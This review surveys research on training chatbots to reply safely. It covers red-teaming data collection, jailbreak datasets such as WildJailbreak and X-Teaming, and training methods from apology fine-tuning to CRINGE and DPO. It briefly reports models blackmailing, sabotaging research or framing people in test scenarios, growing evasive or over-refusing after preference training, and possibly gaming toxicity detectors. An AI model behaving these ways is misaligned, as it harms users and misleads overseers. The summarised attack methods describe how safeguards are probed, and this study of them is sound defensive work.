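A second experiment gives better evidence that the rules help. The researchers trained another model, Canary, to read a conversation and write a safety label and suitable rules of thumb. They then put Canary's rules into GPT-3's prompt and told it to explain them gently, without fine-tuning it. Judges preferred the guided answers about two to three times as often as the unguided ones, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. They also preferred answers guided by Canary's rules to answers guided by irrelevant or random rules, by 55.7% to 28.4%, which suggests that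 part of the improvement came from matching the rules to the conversation and not just from the instruction to be gentle.

### Teaching a chatbot to apologise

When someone objected to an unsafe remark, BlenderBot apologised only 19.2% of the time. It often defended the remark or ignored the complaint, as people on Reddit often do. After Ung and colleagues fine-tuned it on equal parts SaFeRDialogues and ordinary chat, it apologised about 90% of the time.

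Crowdworkers judged the fine-tuned model's replies more likely than BlenderBot's to lead to a civil conversation, by 83 to 17. The more relevant comparison is with a BlenderBot whose safety layer used templates to change the subject. The fine-tuned model beat it by 81 to 19 on civility and 65 to 35 on engagingness. Changing the subject after a complaint looks like a refusal to listen, even when the new topic is harmless. These are the clearest results in favour of replies written for the conversation, although they cover only replies to complaints.

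The model was less reliable about when to apologise. When one user said it was sexist that women once could not vote, the chatbot apologised as though the user had accused it of sexism. It also apologised to a user who complained about a rude hairdresser.

An early version used the word "sorry" in 25% of ordinary replies, and only 40% of those uses made sense. It had learned a shortcut from its training data, where the ordinary conversations came with short descriptions of each speaker's personality and the apology data didn't. The model could therefore treat a missing description as a sign that somebody had complained. Removing the descriptions from the ordinary data reduced the share of ordinary replies containing "sorry" to 6.1%, close to BlenderBot's 4.7%, and most of the remaining uses expressed sympathy.

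A more awkward problem is that the chatbot's replies became formulaic again. More than 80% of its answers to complaints were one of five nearly identical apologies. The most common one thanked the user for pointing out the problem and promised to "reflect on that". All five began with "I'm sorry, I", an opening that appeared in only 2% of the human replies in the dataset, which were much more varied.

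Ung and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might ask why anybody should collect thousands of replies when one canned apology would work almost as well. They answer that the model learned the sentence it uses most from data and can still adapt it, for example by telling a frightened user that it didn't mean to scare them. They also suggest that choosing words more randomly would give more variety than the beam search they used. That would improve the wording, but the apology would still be untrue, because the system doesn't learn from the complaint. A chatbot that has just promised to reflect will make the same remark again in the next conversation.

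### Repairing a reply after the chatbot has written it

Zhang and colleagues used their safe alternatives to train a rewriter, a separate model that turns an unsafe reply into a safe one based on the context. They applied it to the replies of four Chinese chatbots without changing the chatbots' own training, so this was a two-stage system rather than baked-in safety. A developer could also run such a rewriter over training data and fine-tune a chatbot on the replies it produces, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

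According to their safety classifier, the rewriter removed 60% to 68% of the unsafe replies. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. Each reply's score was the classifier's estimate that it was safe. This training raised the reduction to between 80% and 86%, though that was measured with the same classifier.

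Human judges therefore provide a more useful check. In a sample of 100 cases, they called 92.6% of the original replies unsafe, 36.5% of the rewritten ones and 9.7% after the extra training. The rewritten replies were about as fluent and relevant as the originals, but the originals scored only 2.27 out of 5 for relevance. In some failures the rewriter copied the unsafe reply, and in others it deleted one insulting word but left the sentence insulting.

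In the most relevant test for written replies, the researchers hid the context from the rewriter. A rewriter that saw only the unsafe reply left between 21% and 59% more unsafe replies than one that also saw the context, depending on the chatbot. Without the context, a rewriter can't tell what a reply is agreeing with.

### Replies written from a policy

Models soon became good enough to write the safe replies themselves. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked a chatbot to answer a provocative request, then to criticise its answer using a principle from a short list written by people, and then to revise it. After several rounds they kept the last revision and fine-tuned a model to give that answer straight away.

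Meta used a simpler method, context distillation, for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Developers put an instruction such as "be safe and responsible" before a risky request and collected the model's answer. They then deleted the instruction and trained the model on the request and answer alone, which made it more likely to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only if a scoring model rated it higher than the answer given without the instruction.

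Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, describes how Anthropic's model Claude uses the document to write training conversations and replies, and to rank possible replies. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Lawfare that the company can give a model the full document and ask it to think carefully about what it should do under the constitution. The results can then serve as examples for fine-tuning.

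The most detailed recent account is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026). They followed six steps to build a dataset of conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas.

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve that message.
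5. Generate a reply with extra instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section, and have it rewrite the reply to fit.

The fifth step resembles context distillation and the sixth resembles critique and revision. The sixth reduced bad behavior the most. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often the fine-tuned model behaved badly in invented scenarios that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The rate was about 1% with the full procedure, 2% without the fourth step (a difference within the margin of error) and 19% without the sixth.

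The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed the right decision, so the model seems to have learned something from the reasons that it did not learn from the decision alone.

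The company that makes the model ran these experiments, and they didn't measure toxicity. An AI that has learned not to blackmail an engineer may still give rude replies. But the finding fits the earlier result for Prost, which disagreed with offensive comments much more often when its training included the rule behind the reply.

### Whose norms the replies express

A safe reply written for the conversation often tells the user how to live, which a non sequitur doesn't do, so somebody has to decide which social norms the reply should express.

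In one ProsocialDialog conversation, the user wants to cut ties with a grandmother and an aunt, and explains that they had cut the user off after an abortion. The rules attached to the conversation favour reconciliation, and the reply says that relatives should be there for one another "no matter what". Many people would consider that poor advice, and some would find it cruel. The quality checks targeted incoherent or rude replies, so they were unlikely to catch this one, which is coherent and polite.

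The 212 workers who made ProsocialDialog all lived in the United States or Canada. Of those who answered a survey, 73% were white, 62% leaned liberal and 62% had no religion. Kim and colleagues warn that agreement among such a group doesn't make a judgment morally correct and may favour majority opinions over those of marginalised people. Their design at least makes the norms visible. Canary generates the rules and a separate model generates the reply, so a developer can update the rules for another culture without retraining the chatbot.

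Politics raises the same difficulty. In one SafeConv example, a user asks whether China's COVID-19 controls are excessive. The original reply implies that they are, and the dataset lists it as unsafe because it touches on a sensitive topic. An annotator wrote the safe alternative for this particular conversation, but it is still a non sequitur that claims to have no opinion and suggests talking about something else.

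A written policy moves the decision from crowdworkers to the developer. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on its constitution, and the published document credits many contributors inside and outside the company. Anyone can read it and object to a particular passage, which is much harder to do with ProsocialDialog's 160,000 rules of thumb, but Anthropic still decides whether to change the passage.

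## The case for training on conversations with attackers

The argument for training on conversations with attackers is that a model should train on the inputs that make it fail. A safe reply helps most after a message that would otherwise draw a bad one. Ordinary conversations contain few such messages, so a developer who wants them has to pay people to attack the chatbot or build a program to do it.

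The likelihood loss shows why their rarity matters. If a share *ε* of the training pairs have provoking contexts, the average loss over all pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{provoking}}$$

Suppose one pair in a thousand is provoking, and the average loss is 3 on both provoking and ordinary pairs. Halving the loss on the provoking pairs lowers the total by 0.0015. A 0.05% improvement on the ordinary pairs would lower it just as much, so training puts very little pressure on the model to handle provocation well. Collecting attacks increases that pressure by raising *ε*, the share of pairs that are provoking.

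Real users are probably much more hostile than that. Xu and colleagues cite studies from 2005 and 2008 suggesting that one in ten chatbot conversations may include unprovoked abuse. They also warn that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which becomes dangerous when the user is hostile.

Reddit has plenty of hostility, but most of it is people being rude to each other, not looking for a question that will make a chatbot say something awful. The classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on existing data did far worse on attacks against chatbots than on ordinary offensive messages.

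### Fooling a classifier, round after round

The method comes from computer security, where some programmers write software and others look for flaws in it. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* applied the method to offensive language in 2019, with crowdworkers attacking a classifier.

The researchers trained a classifier on about 115,000 Wikipedia comments. They then asked workers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger but that the classifier would label safe. A worker could earn up to five points per session, with two attempts at each point, and saw the classifier's label after every attempt. The points had no cash value. Once the researchers had 1,000 messages that the classifier had wrongly labeled safe, they retrained it on those messages and started the next round with the new version.

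Workers scored an average of 4.56 out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, they had to fool both the newest classifier and the original. Requiring both made almost no difference, because under 1% of messages in those rounds fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

A comparison within the third round is more convincing than the falling scores because it uses the same workers and messages. About 83% of the messages they submitted got past the original classifier, but only 18% got past both.

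The researchers also tested whether any 3,000 extra offensive messages would have helped as much. They collected 3,000 from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained a second series of classifiers on them. The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages after three rounds.

| Added to the Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages that fooled a classifier |
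|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Messages that fooled a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, because the researchers kept only messages that the original classifier had missed. The other two figures in that column show that, with the same amount of new data, training on successful attacks raised the score on such attacks by 26 points more than training on ordinary insults did. The classifier in the last row had an advantage, though, because its training messages were collected in the same way as the test messages.

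Attackers wrote differently because obvious insults no longer worked. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with at most 2.6% in any round of attacks. When people sorted 100 messages of each kind, they classed 60% of the ordinary messages as bullying, compared with 28% of first-round attacks. They classed 16% of the ordinary messages as aimed at a protected group, such as a race or religion, compared with 25% of first-round attacks. A developer who collected only ordinary insults would therefore get fewer of the messages that most need attention, such as those aimed at protected groups.

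The classifier also became more prone to false alarms as it improved. On Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 82% to 86% over the three rounds, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%.

For a fourth round, the researchers showed workers part of a polite conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. Scores went back up to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. In one example, one speaker says they love to read and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply contains no offensive words and means little out of context.

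After retraining, the classifier scored 66.4 on these messages when it could see the earlier turns and 59.0 when it couldn't. A much simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of the words, fell from 37.1 to 23.6 when the earlier turns were added. Collecting attacks in context is therefore useful only if the model can use the context.

### Provoking the chatbot itself

In those rounds the attackers wrote the offensive messages themselves. A chatbot developer also has to worry about the chatbot's replies, which can be toxic even when the user's question is civil. In 2020, Xu and colleagues therefore had attackers target the chatbot instead of the classifier, and called the result Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

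In each 14-turn conversation, a crowdworker provoked the bot and labelled its replies safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. For an unsafe reply, the worker guessed how many people would object to it: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or over half. The bots included BlenderBot with and without safety measures, and one that the researchers had deliberately made hostile.

The finished dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and the bots produced a third of those. That is roughly 10,000 unsafe replies, or about a quarter of everything the bots said. Nearly four in five conversations contain at least one of these replies.

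These numbers are a strong argument for paying attackers. In polite chat, a classifier flagged 1.8% of BlenderBot's replies. At that rate, a developer would need more than half a million replies to find 10,000 unsafe ones, whereas the attackers needed about 40,000. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different bots and different judges, but the gap is far too large to be explained by those differences.

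Offensive messages drew an unsafe reply about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for messages that were safe in themselves. The safe messages are less efficient at drawing unsafe replies but arguably more valuable to collect, because a filter on the user's messages should let them through.

### What made the collection work

Xu and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to find out when attackers succeeded. The percentages below are their estimates converted into changes in the odds.

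Many workers started by swearing at the bot. Existing classifiers already catch that, so the researchers learned little from these conversations. They then gave workers new instructions, which suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 20%, and the odds that the worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30%.

The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each further utterance in a conversation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to workers discovering the bot's weak points. That is plausible, but the workers' messages also got more offensive as conversations went on, so some of the increase may come from the bot responding to more offensive messages rather than from the workers' growing skill.

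The third factor was letting workers return. Each session a worker completed raised the odds of success by about 4%. Workers who came back had also provoked more unsafe replies in their first session than those who did the task only once. Repeat sessions therefore gave workers practice and kept the most talented ones. However, a small group of enthusiasts could supply much of the data, so that the dataset over-represents their favourite tricks.

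### What the conversations trained

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train the safety classifier of a two-stage system, not the chatbot itself. The table compares classifiers with 622 million parameters, again by F1 score for unsafe messages.

| Training data | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages that fooled a classifier | Attacks on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets only | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
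| Plus the new conversations, without preceding turns | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Plus the new conversations, with preceding turns | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

The classifier's score on attacks rose by 20 points, while its scores on the older tests fell by two points or less. Nearly 18 of the 20 points came without showing the classifier any earlier part of the conversation. The attackers' material therefore mattered more than the ability to read earlier messages, at least for this classifier.

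Using a larger classifier or more ordinary data made little or no difference to the attack score. A classifier less than half the size, trained on the same earlier datasets, scored 61.0, so the extra size had gained nothing. Adding a large quantity of Reddit and other conversation, labelled by an earlier classifier, brought the score only to 61.5. These comparisons are some of the best evidence for training on attack data, which was the only change that made a real difference.

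The test conversations came from the same collection as the training conversations, so the score of 80.8 is for attacks similar to those in the training data. In the two-stage system, the new classifier raised the OK rate on held-out attacks from 87.2% to 94.4%.

A developer could also have used the improved classifier to decide which training pairs should get a canned reply or a non sequitur. Xu and colleagues used other classifiers for this, so the attackers' work didn't affect their baked-in models in that way either.

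### Putting a safe reply after the provocation

To train the chatbot itself, a developer has to supply the reply it should have given. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, did this for DialoGPT. They began by measuring how provoking each context was. For a context *c*, they sampled a set *R* of ten replies from a chatbot and calculated

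$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \text{unsafe}(c, r)$$

where unsafe(*c*, *r*) is 1 if either of two classifiers flags the reply *r* and 0 otherwise. A context that draws six unsafe replies out of ten scores 0.6.

They took 38,472 messages people wrote in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations. Of these, 14,302 scored at least 0.5 with all three chatbots they tested. More toxic messages usually scored higher, but the subject mattered too. Insults were more toxic than threats on average, yet threats drew more unsafe replies.

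The researchers then trained a language model to write a message that might have come before a given reply. They scored the new messages in the same way, kept the provoking ones and generated extra messages for neglected subjects. Medical topics, for example, had made up only 0.4% of the first batch. The final dataset, BAD+, has 122,692 contexts in 12 categories, with more than 3,000 in each.

They used the non sequitur of Xu and colleagues for the target replies, then fine-tuned DialoGPT on these pairs and ordinary chat in a 4:1 ratio. In one experiment, they compared strongly provoking contexts (a score of at least 0.5) with weaker ones, using equal numbers from each category. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies.

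| Contexts used for fine-tuning | Strongly provoking test contexts | Weaker test contexts | All test contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| Weaker | 28.2% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| Strongly provoking | 21.3% | 13.5% | 17.4% |

This directly tests whether a model should train on the inputs that make it fail, and the results support a qualified yes. Training on strongly provoking contexts worked better than training on weaker ones against strong provocation, and about equally well against weak provocation. But the weaker contexts had already produced most of the improvement, so including some provocation in the data mattered much more than including the most effective kind.

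In a separate comparison, BAD+ reduced unsafe replies more than the same number of contexts from the original dataset. Its advantage was largest in the five categories where the original had the least data, which suggests that subject coverage was part of the reason.

Classifiers, not people, selected the contexts and scored the replies. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand, 86% of the safety labels were right. That 14% error rate is nearly as large as the 17.4% of replies that remained unsafe, so differences of a few points between the rows may not mean much. The fall from 47.5% is too big to dismiss for that reason. But a model can also produce such a fall by constantly changing the subject, and the unsafe rate doesn't show how often it did so unnecessarily.

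Zhang and colleagues also showed that the process needs few human attacks. They started again with 128 examples chosen at random, whose average provocation score was 0.25. After three cycles of generating, filtering and retraining, they had more than 1,000 varied contexts with an average score close to 0.5.

### Programs as attackers

The backward-writing model still learned from people who had been trying to cause trouble, but *Why So Toxic?* started with posts that weren't written for a chatbot. The researchers took a million comments from 4chan's politics board and another million from four Reddit forums. They fed these to two chatbots and scored both the comments and the chatbots' replies for toxicity with Perspective API, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments.

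When a small version of BlenderBot replied to the 4chan comments, about 8.4% of its replies were toxic, and 62% of those toxic replies followed a comment that the tool had classified as harmless. Harmless comments drew a toxic reply less often than toxic comments did (about 7% of the time, compared with 11%), but there were many more of them. Questions and political subjects stood out among the harmless comments that drew toxic replies.

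The researchers built an attacker by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on those comments so that it would write similar ones. They sampled 3,000 new messages from it and tried them on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, which they had not used to build the attacker. A safety classifier flagged 5.8% of BlenderBot's replies, compared with 3.1% of its replies to messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

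So the program did better than the human attackers, although the test put the humans at a disadvantage because it used single messages, and the crowdworkers had designed theirs to work within a conversation. The toxicity scores are also unreliable. When three of the researchers labelled 950 sentences, a majority of them agreed with only 53% of Perspective API's toxic flags.

The attacking program supplied no safe replies, so the researchers instead tested the BlenderBot that Ung and colleagues had fine-tuned on SaFeRDialogues, whose target replies are people's polite responses to complaints. Harmless messages from the attacker drew toxic replies from the ordinary BlenderBot 6.67% of the time and from the fine-tuned model 2.77% of the time. With a stronger version of the attack, fine-tuning reduced the rate from 9.90% to 5.73%. Training on polite responses to complaints evidently made the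 model less toxic even in conversations without complaints, but a dataset with safe replies to the attacker's own messages might have reduced toxicity further.

### Attacks on general assistants

As assistants replaced social chatbots, developers had to deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on chat logs from users who had tried jailbreaks without being asked to. A language model identified 105,000 uses of jailbreaking tactics in the logs and grouped them into about 5,700 types. Other models then applied combinations of these tactics to plain harmful requests, and filters removed results that were off-topic or no longer harmful.

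The logs support the claim that ordinary training data contain too few attacks. The researchers selected user prompts that had gotten past a lightly trained model. These prompts used about six tactics each, while prompts in three public safety-training datasets used about two. Selecting prompts this way was likely to produce a gap, but the public datasets clearly lacked prompts like these.

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies. It is synthetic, so models rather than crowdworkers wrote the target replies. Its four parts are plain harmful requests, disguised ones, and two sets of harmless prompts, one resembling each kind of harmful request. A model trained only on disguised attacks could learn to refuse anything with an elaborate set-up, such as a request for a short story. Training on the harmless prompts as well teaches it when to answer.

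The researchers trained models on general instruction data mixed with different amounts of WildJailbreak. Adding more WildJailbreak data made the models steadily safer against both plain and disguised requests, and did not lower their general abilities, as measured by more than 15 tests. Training on either type of request gave some protection against the other, but training on both worked best. Each of the dataset's four parts contributed to the balance between safety and over-refusal. Harmful language is only one of the risks the dataset covers, so these results are evidence about safety in general more than about insults.

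WildJailbreak consists of single prompts, whereas the crowdworkers of 2020 had 14 turns to work with. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automated these longer attacks. One model plans a conversation that gradually approaches a harmful request, and another conducts it. A third scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These scores serve the same purpose as the crowdworkers' safety labels, and the attacking model can use them to adjust its approach, much as the workers learned a bot's weaknesses during a session.

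They used the system to build XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful behaviours. Where the attacked model had given a harmful reply, they kept the manipulative build-up and replaced the reply with a new target, a model-written refusal meant to be helpful as well as safe. Zhang and colleagues made the same change, using non sequiturs as the new replies.

Models fine-tuned on 14,000 of these conversations were 28.3% better at resisting multi-turn attacks than models trained on SafeMTData, the best earlier set of this kind. They also kept their general abilities and their safety on single prompts across 12 tests. Rahman and colleagues count only about 1,500 conversations in SafeMTData, so the advantage may come as much from the quantity of data as from the quality of the attacks.

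Like the earlier developers, people who train on XGuard-Train add ordinary training data. *TRACE* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on 20,000 XGuard-Train conversations and 10,000 general training examples.

*TRACE* also describes a model trained on preference pairs from multi-turn attacks. This approach can use the harmful replies from successful attacks, which the other datasets discard. The developer only needs to add a better reply to the same conversation, and training then pushes the model towards the better reply and away from the harmful one. The dataset, released with an attack called Red Queen, has 11,200 pairs. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote the better replies, so the 8-billion-parameter model in training learned from a model about 50 times its size.

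## The case against relying on safe examples alone

The crowdworkers who attacked chatbots for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue drew out roughly 10,000 unsafe replies. A developer who fine-tunes only on safe replies discards all of these examples of what a chatbot shouldn't say. Critics of this approach think it wastes some of the most useful data.

The argument starts from the likelihood loss, which has no term for bad replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a safe reply a probability of 0.1 and an insult 0.2. If training raises the safe reply to 0.3 and lowers all other replies in proportion, the insult still has a probability of about 0.16. It is now less likely than the safe reply, but just as likely as before relative to everything else the chatbot might say. In a new conversation, where nobody has supplied a safe reply, the model has had no direct training against insults.

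Supporters of safe examples can answer that a chatbot trained on enough varied examples will learn to reply safely in new contexts too. BlenderBot's flagged replies on Reddit contexts fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, which suggests that imitation alone is quite effective. This leaves open how much other training signals add, and whether they work without safe examples.

### Training on bad replies

The simplest way to train on a bad reply, called unlikelihood training, is to lower the probability of each of its tokens. The freed probability can go to any other token, sensible or not. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each bad token with an alternative to which the model already gives a high probability.

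A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The CRINGE method samples an alternative from the model's five highest-scoring tokens, leaving out the bad one. The loss for the bad token is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

where *s⁻* is the bad token's score and *s⁺* is the alternative's. If the bad token scores 2 and the alternative scores 1, the loss is about 1.31. If training reverses the scores, it falls to 0.31. Good replies still use the likelihood loss, and a weight controls how much the bad ones count.

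Adolphs and colleagues applied this to a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot trained on Reddit. After one round of training, they generated new replies with the model, labelled them with a classifier, added them to the data and trained again. The table shows how often a classifier rated replies to toxic Wikipedia comments as safe, and the F1 overlap between generated and human replies in polite chat.

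| Method | Safe replies | F1 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.4% | 0.159 |
| Classifier picks the best of several candidate replies | 74.6% | 0.153 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 0.165 |
| Director, which builds a classifier into the chatbot | 95.2% | 0.164 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 0.165 |
| CRINGE, with repeated training | 99.9% | 0.166 |

The classifier that scored these replies had also labelled the extra training data, so the last figure needs an independent check. A separate classifier, Perspective API, rated 77.2% of the original model's replies safe, 97.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after repeated training.

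The comparison shows that how a developer uses bad replies matters, but it does not show that a developer needs them, because no model in it was trained on good examples alone. Some of the safe replies were also poor. The final model answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, asking about pets and adding that it had a cat. That reply is almost a non sequitur, but it contains nothing a safety classifier should flag.

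Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, did include a model trained only on safe replies. Their method, LOT, uses two helper models, one fine-tuned on safe replies and the other on toxic ones. The chatbot then trains with the loss

$$J = \xi\,\mathcal{L} - \gamma\,D(p, p_{\text{toxic}}) + \lambda\,D(p, p_{\text{safe}})$$

Here 𝓛 is the likelihood loss, *p* is the chatbot's set of probabilities for the next token, and *p*_toxic and *p*_safe are the toxic and safe helpers' probabilities. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. ξ, γ and λ weight the terms. The loss falls as the chatbot's probabilities move away from the toxic helper's and towards the safe helper's.

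They tested small BlenderBot models on single messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and scored the replies with a toxicity classifier.

| Training | Toxicity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.130 |
| Likelihood loss on all replies, safe and unsafe | 2.825 |
| Likelihood loss on safe replies only | 1.163 |
| LOT without the safe helper | 1.270 |
| LOT without the toxic helper | 1.229 |
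| Full LOT | 0.610 |

Full LOT roughly halved the toxicity left after training on safe replies, which is the most direct evidence here that bad examples help. But training on safe replies alone had already removed 63% of the original toxicity score, and pushing the model away from the toxic helper was no more effective on its own. The full method also depends on a helper trained on safe replies.

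Human judges rated LOT safer than the model trained on all replies, but Khalatbari and colleagues didn't ask them to compare it with the model trained on safe replies only. The evidence that LOT improves on safe examples alone therefore comes from a classifier. LOT adds no delay when the chatbot runs, but the developer has to train two extra models and keep labels for both safe and unsafe replies.

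### How a preference pair changes the model

A preference pair puts the good and bad replies into the same calculation. Developers used to train a separate reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot write high-scoring replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method, known as DPO, with being simpler to implement and more stable to train. For one pair, the loss is

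$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l]\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The context is *x*, the better reply is *y_w* and the worse one is *y_l*. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of π_θ from before DPO. The ratios ρ_w and ρ_l are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the better and worse replies. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the reference during training.

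Suppose the better reply is a calm answer to an insult, the worse reply is an insult in return, and β is 0.5. The probabilities below are far higher than a model would give whole replies, but only their ratios to the starting values matter.

| Stage | Calm answer | Insult | Value in square brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Only the calm answer changes | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
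| Both change as intended | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 0.30 |
| Both become less likely | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.08 | 0.30 |

In the third row, making the insult less likely reduces the loss further, which doesn't happen with the likelihood loss. The fourth row shows a weakness, because the loss is the same as in the third row even though the calm answer is now half as likely as it was at the start. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, and the formula doesn't determine whether those replies are good.

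DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly relative to the reference. In this example, the weight falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.26 in the third row, before it is multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO also normally starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good examples through supervised fine-tuning. If no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the better replies with the likelihood loss.

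### Adding deliberately toxic replies

Both replies in a preference pair can be harmless, with one merely better than the other. *Adversarial DPO* (Kim and Lee, 2024) therefore adds a third, deliberately toxic reply. Its procedure has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary conversations and on 8,000 from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue that end in an unsafe reply. Put a special marker before each unsafe reply.
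2. For each new context, generate two ordinary replies, then use the marker to generate a toxic one.
3. Ask a larger Llama 2 chat model to label the ordinary replies, and discard the pair if both get the same label.
4. Train with the DPO loss and an extra term for the toxic reply.

The extra term goes inside σ, next to the β term:

$$\gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t \mid x)}\right]$$

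Here *y_t* is the toxic reply, π_tox is a frozen copy of the model with the marker switched on, and γ is the term's weight. The loss falls as the model becomes less likely than this copy to write the toxic reply and more likely to write the better one.

GPT-4 judged replies to 772 hostile contexts, as well as replies in polite conversation.

| Training | Toxic, hostile contexts | Evasive, hostile contexts | Evasive, polite chat |
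|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without unsafe replies | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning with marked unsafe replies | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| The same, then adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% |

DPO almost eliminated toxicity, but it also made the model evade many more messages. Kim and Lee suggest that evasive replies are a compromise when the difference between better and worse replies is unclear. Adversarial DPO mostly avoided this evasiveness, but gave about nine toxic replies out of 772, compared with one or two for DPO. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both models started from the same fine-tuned model.

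The result doesn't establish whether preference training beats safe examples on equal data, because both kinds of DPO used extra contexts and replies that the fine-tuned models weren't trained on. Each model also had only one training run, and GPT-4's labels agreed only moderately well with human labels (an F1 score of 0.776 on 300 replies).

Training took about 17 hours on four high-end graphics processors, and labelling took another 12. The method required no newly written safe replies, but it used crowdworkers' labels for the unsafe ones. Training the model to be toxic when given a marker is also risky. A user who discovers the marker might be able to make the model abusive again, and even without the marker, the model fine-tuned on unsafe replies was toxic almost three times as often as the other fine-tuned model.

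### Rewarding safe behaviour

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each of the chatbot's own replies, not a target reply for each context. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used three detectors, one for each form of toxicity they distinguish. Perspective API looked for explicit toxicity and Microsoft's ToxiGen HateBERT for implicit toxicity. If together they found nothing, a third model read the reply with the conversation before it. The reward was

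$$R = R_0 - \lambda R_{\text{KL}}$$

where *R*₀ is +1 for a non-toxic reply and −1 for a toxic one. *R*_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and λ, which they set to 0.2, is the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, a model could earn full marks with harmless nonsense.

After a 90-million-parameter BlenderBot was fine-tuned on ProsocialDialog and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the share of 1.5 million 4chan comments that drew a toxic reply fell only from 15.4% to 14.1%. Reinforcement learning on a selection of those comments then reduced toxicity on a held-out test set from 23.9% to 4.9%, without lowering automatic scores for coherence and grammar.

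This result is weaker evidence against curated examples than it first appears, because the reinforcement stage trained on the same kind of 4chan comments that appeared in the test, while the supervised stage used other conversations. A fair test would also have fine-tuned the model on safe replies to the 4chan comments. The toxicity figures also appear to come from the detectors that supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned to score well on those detectors.

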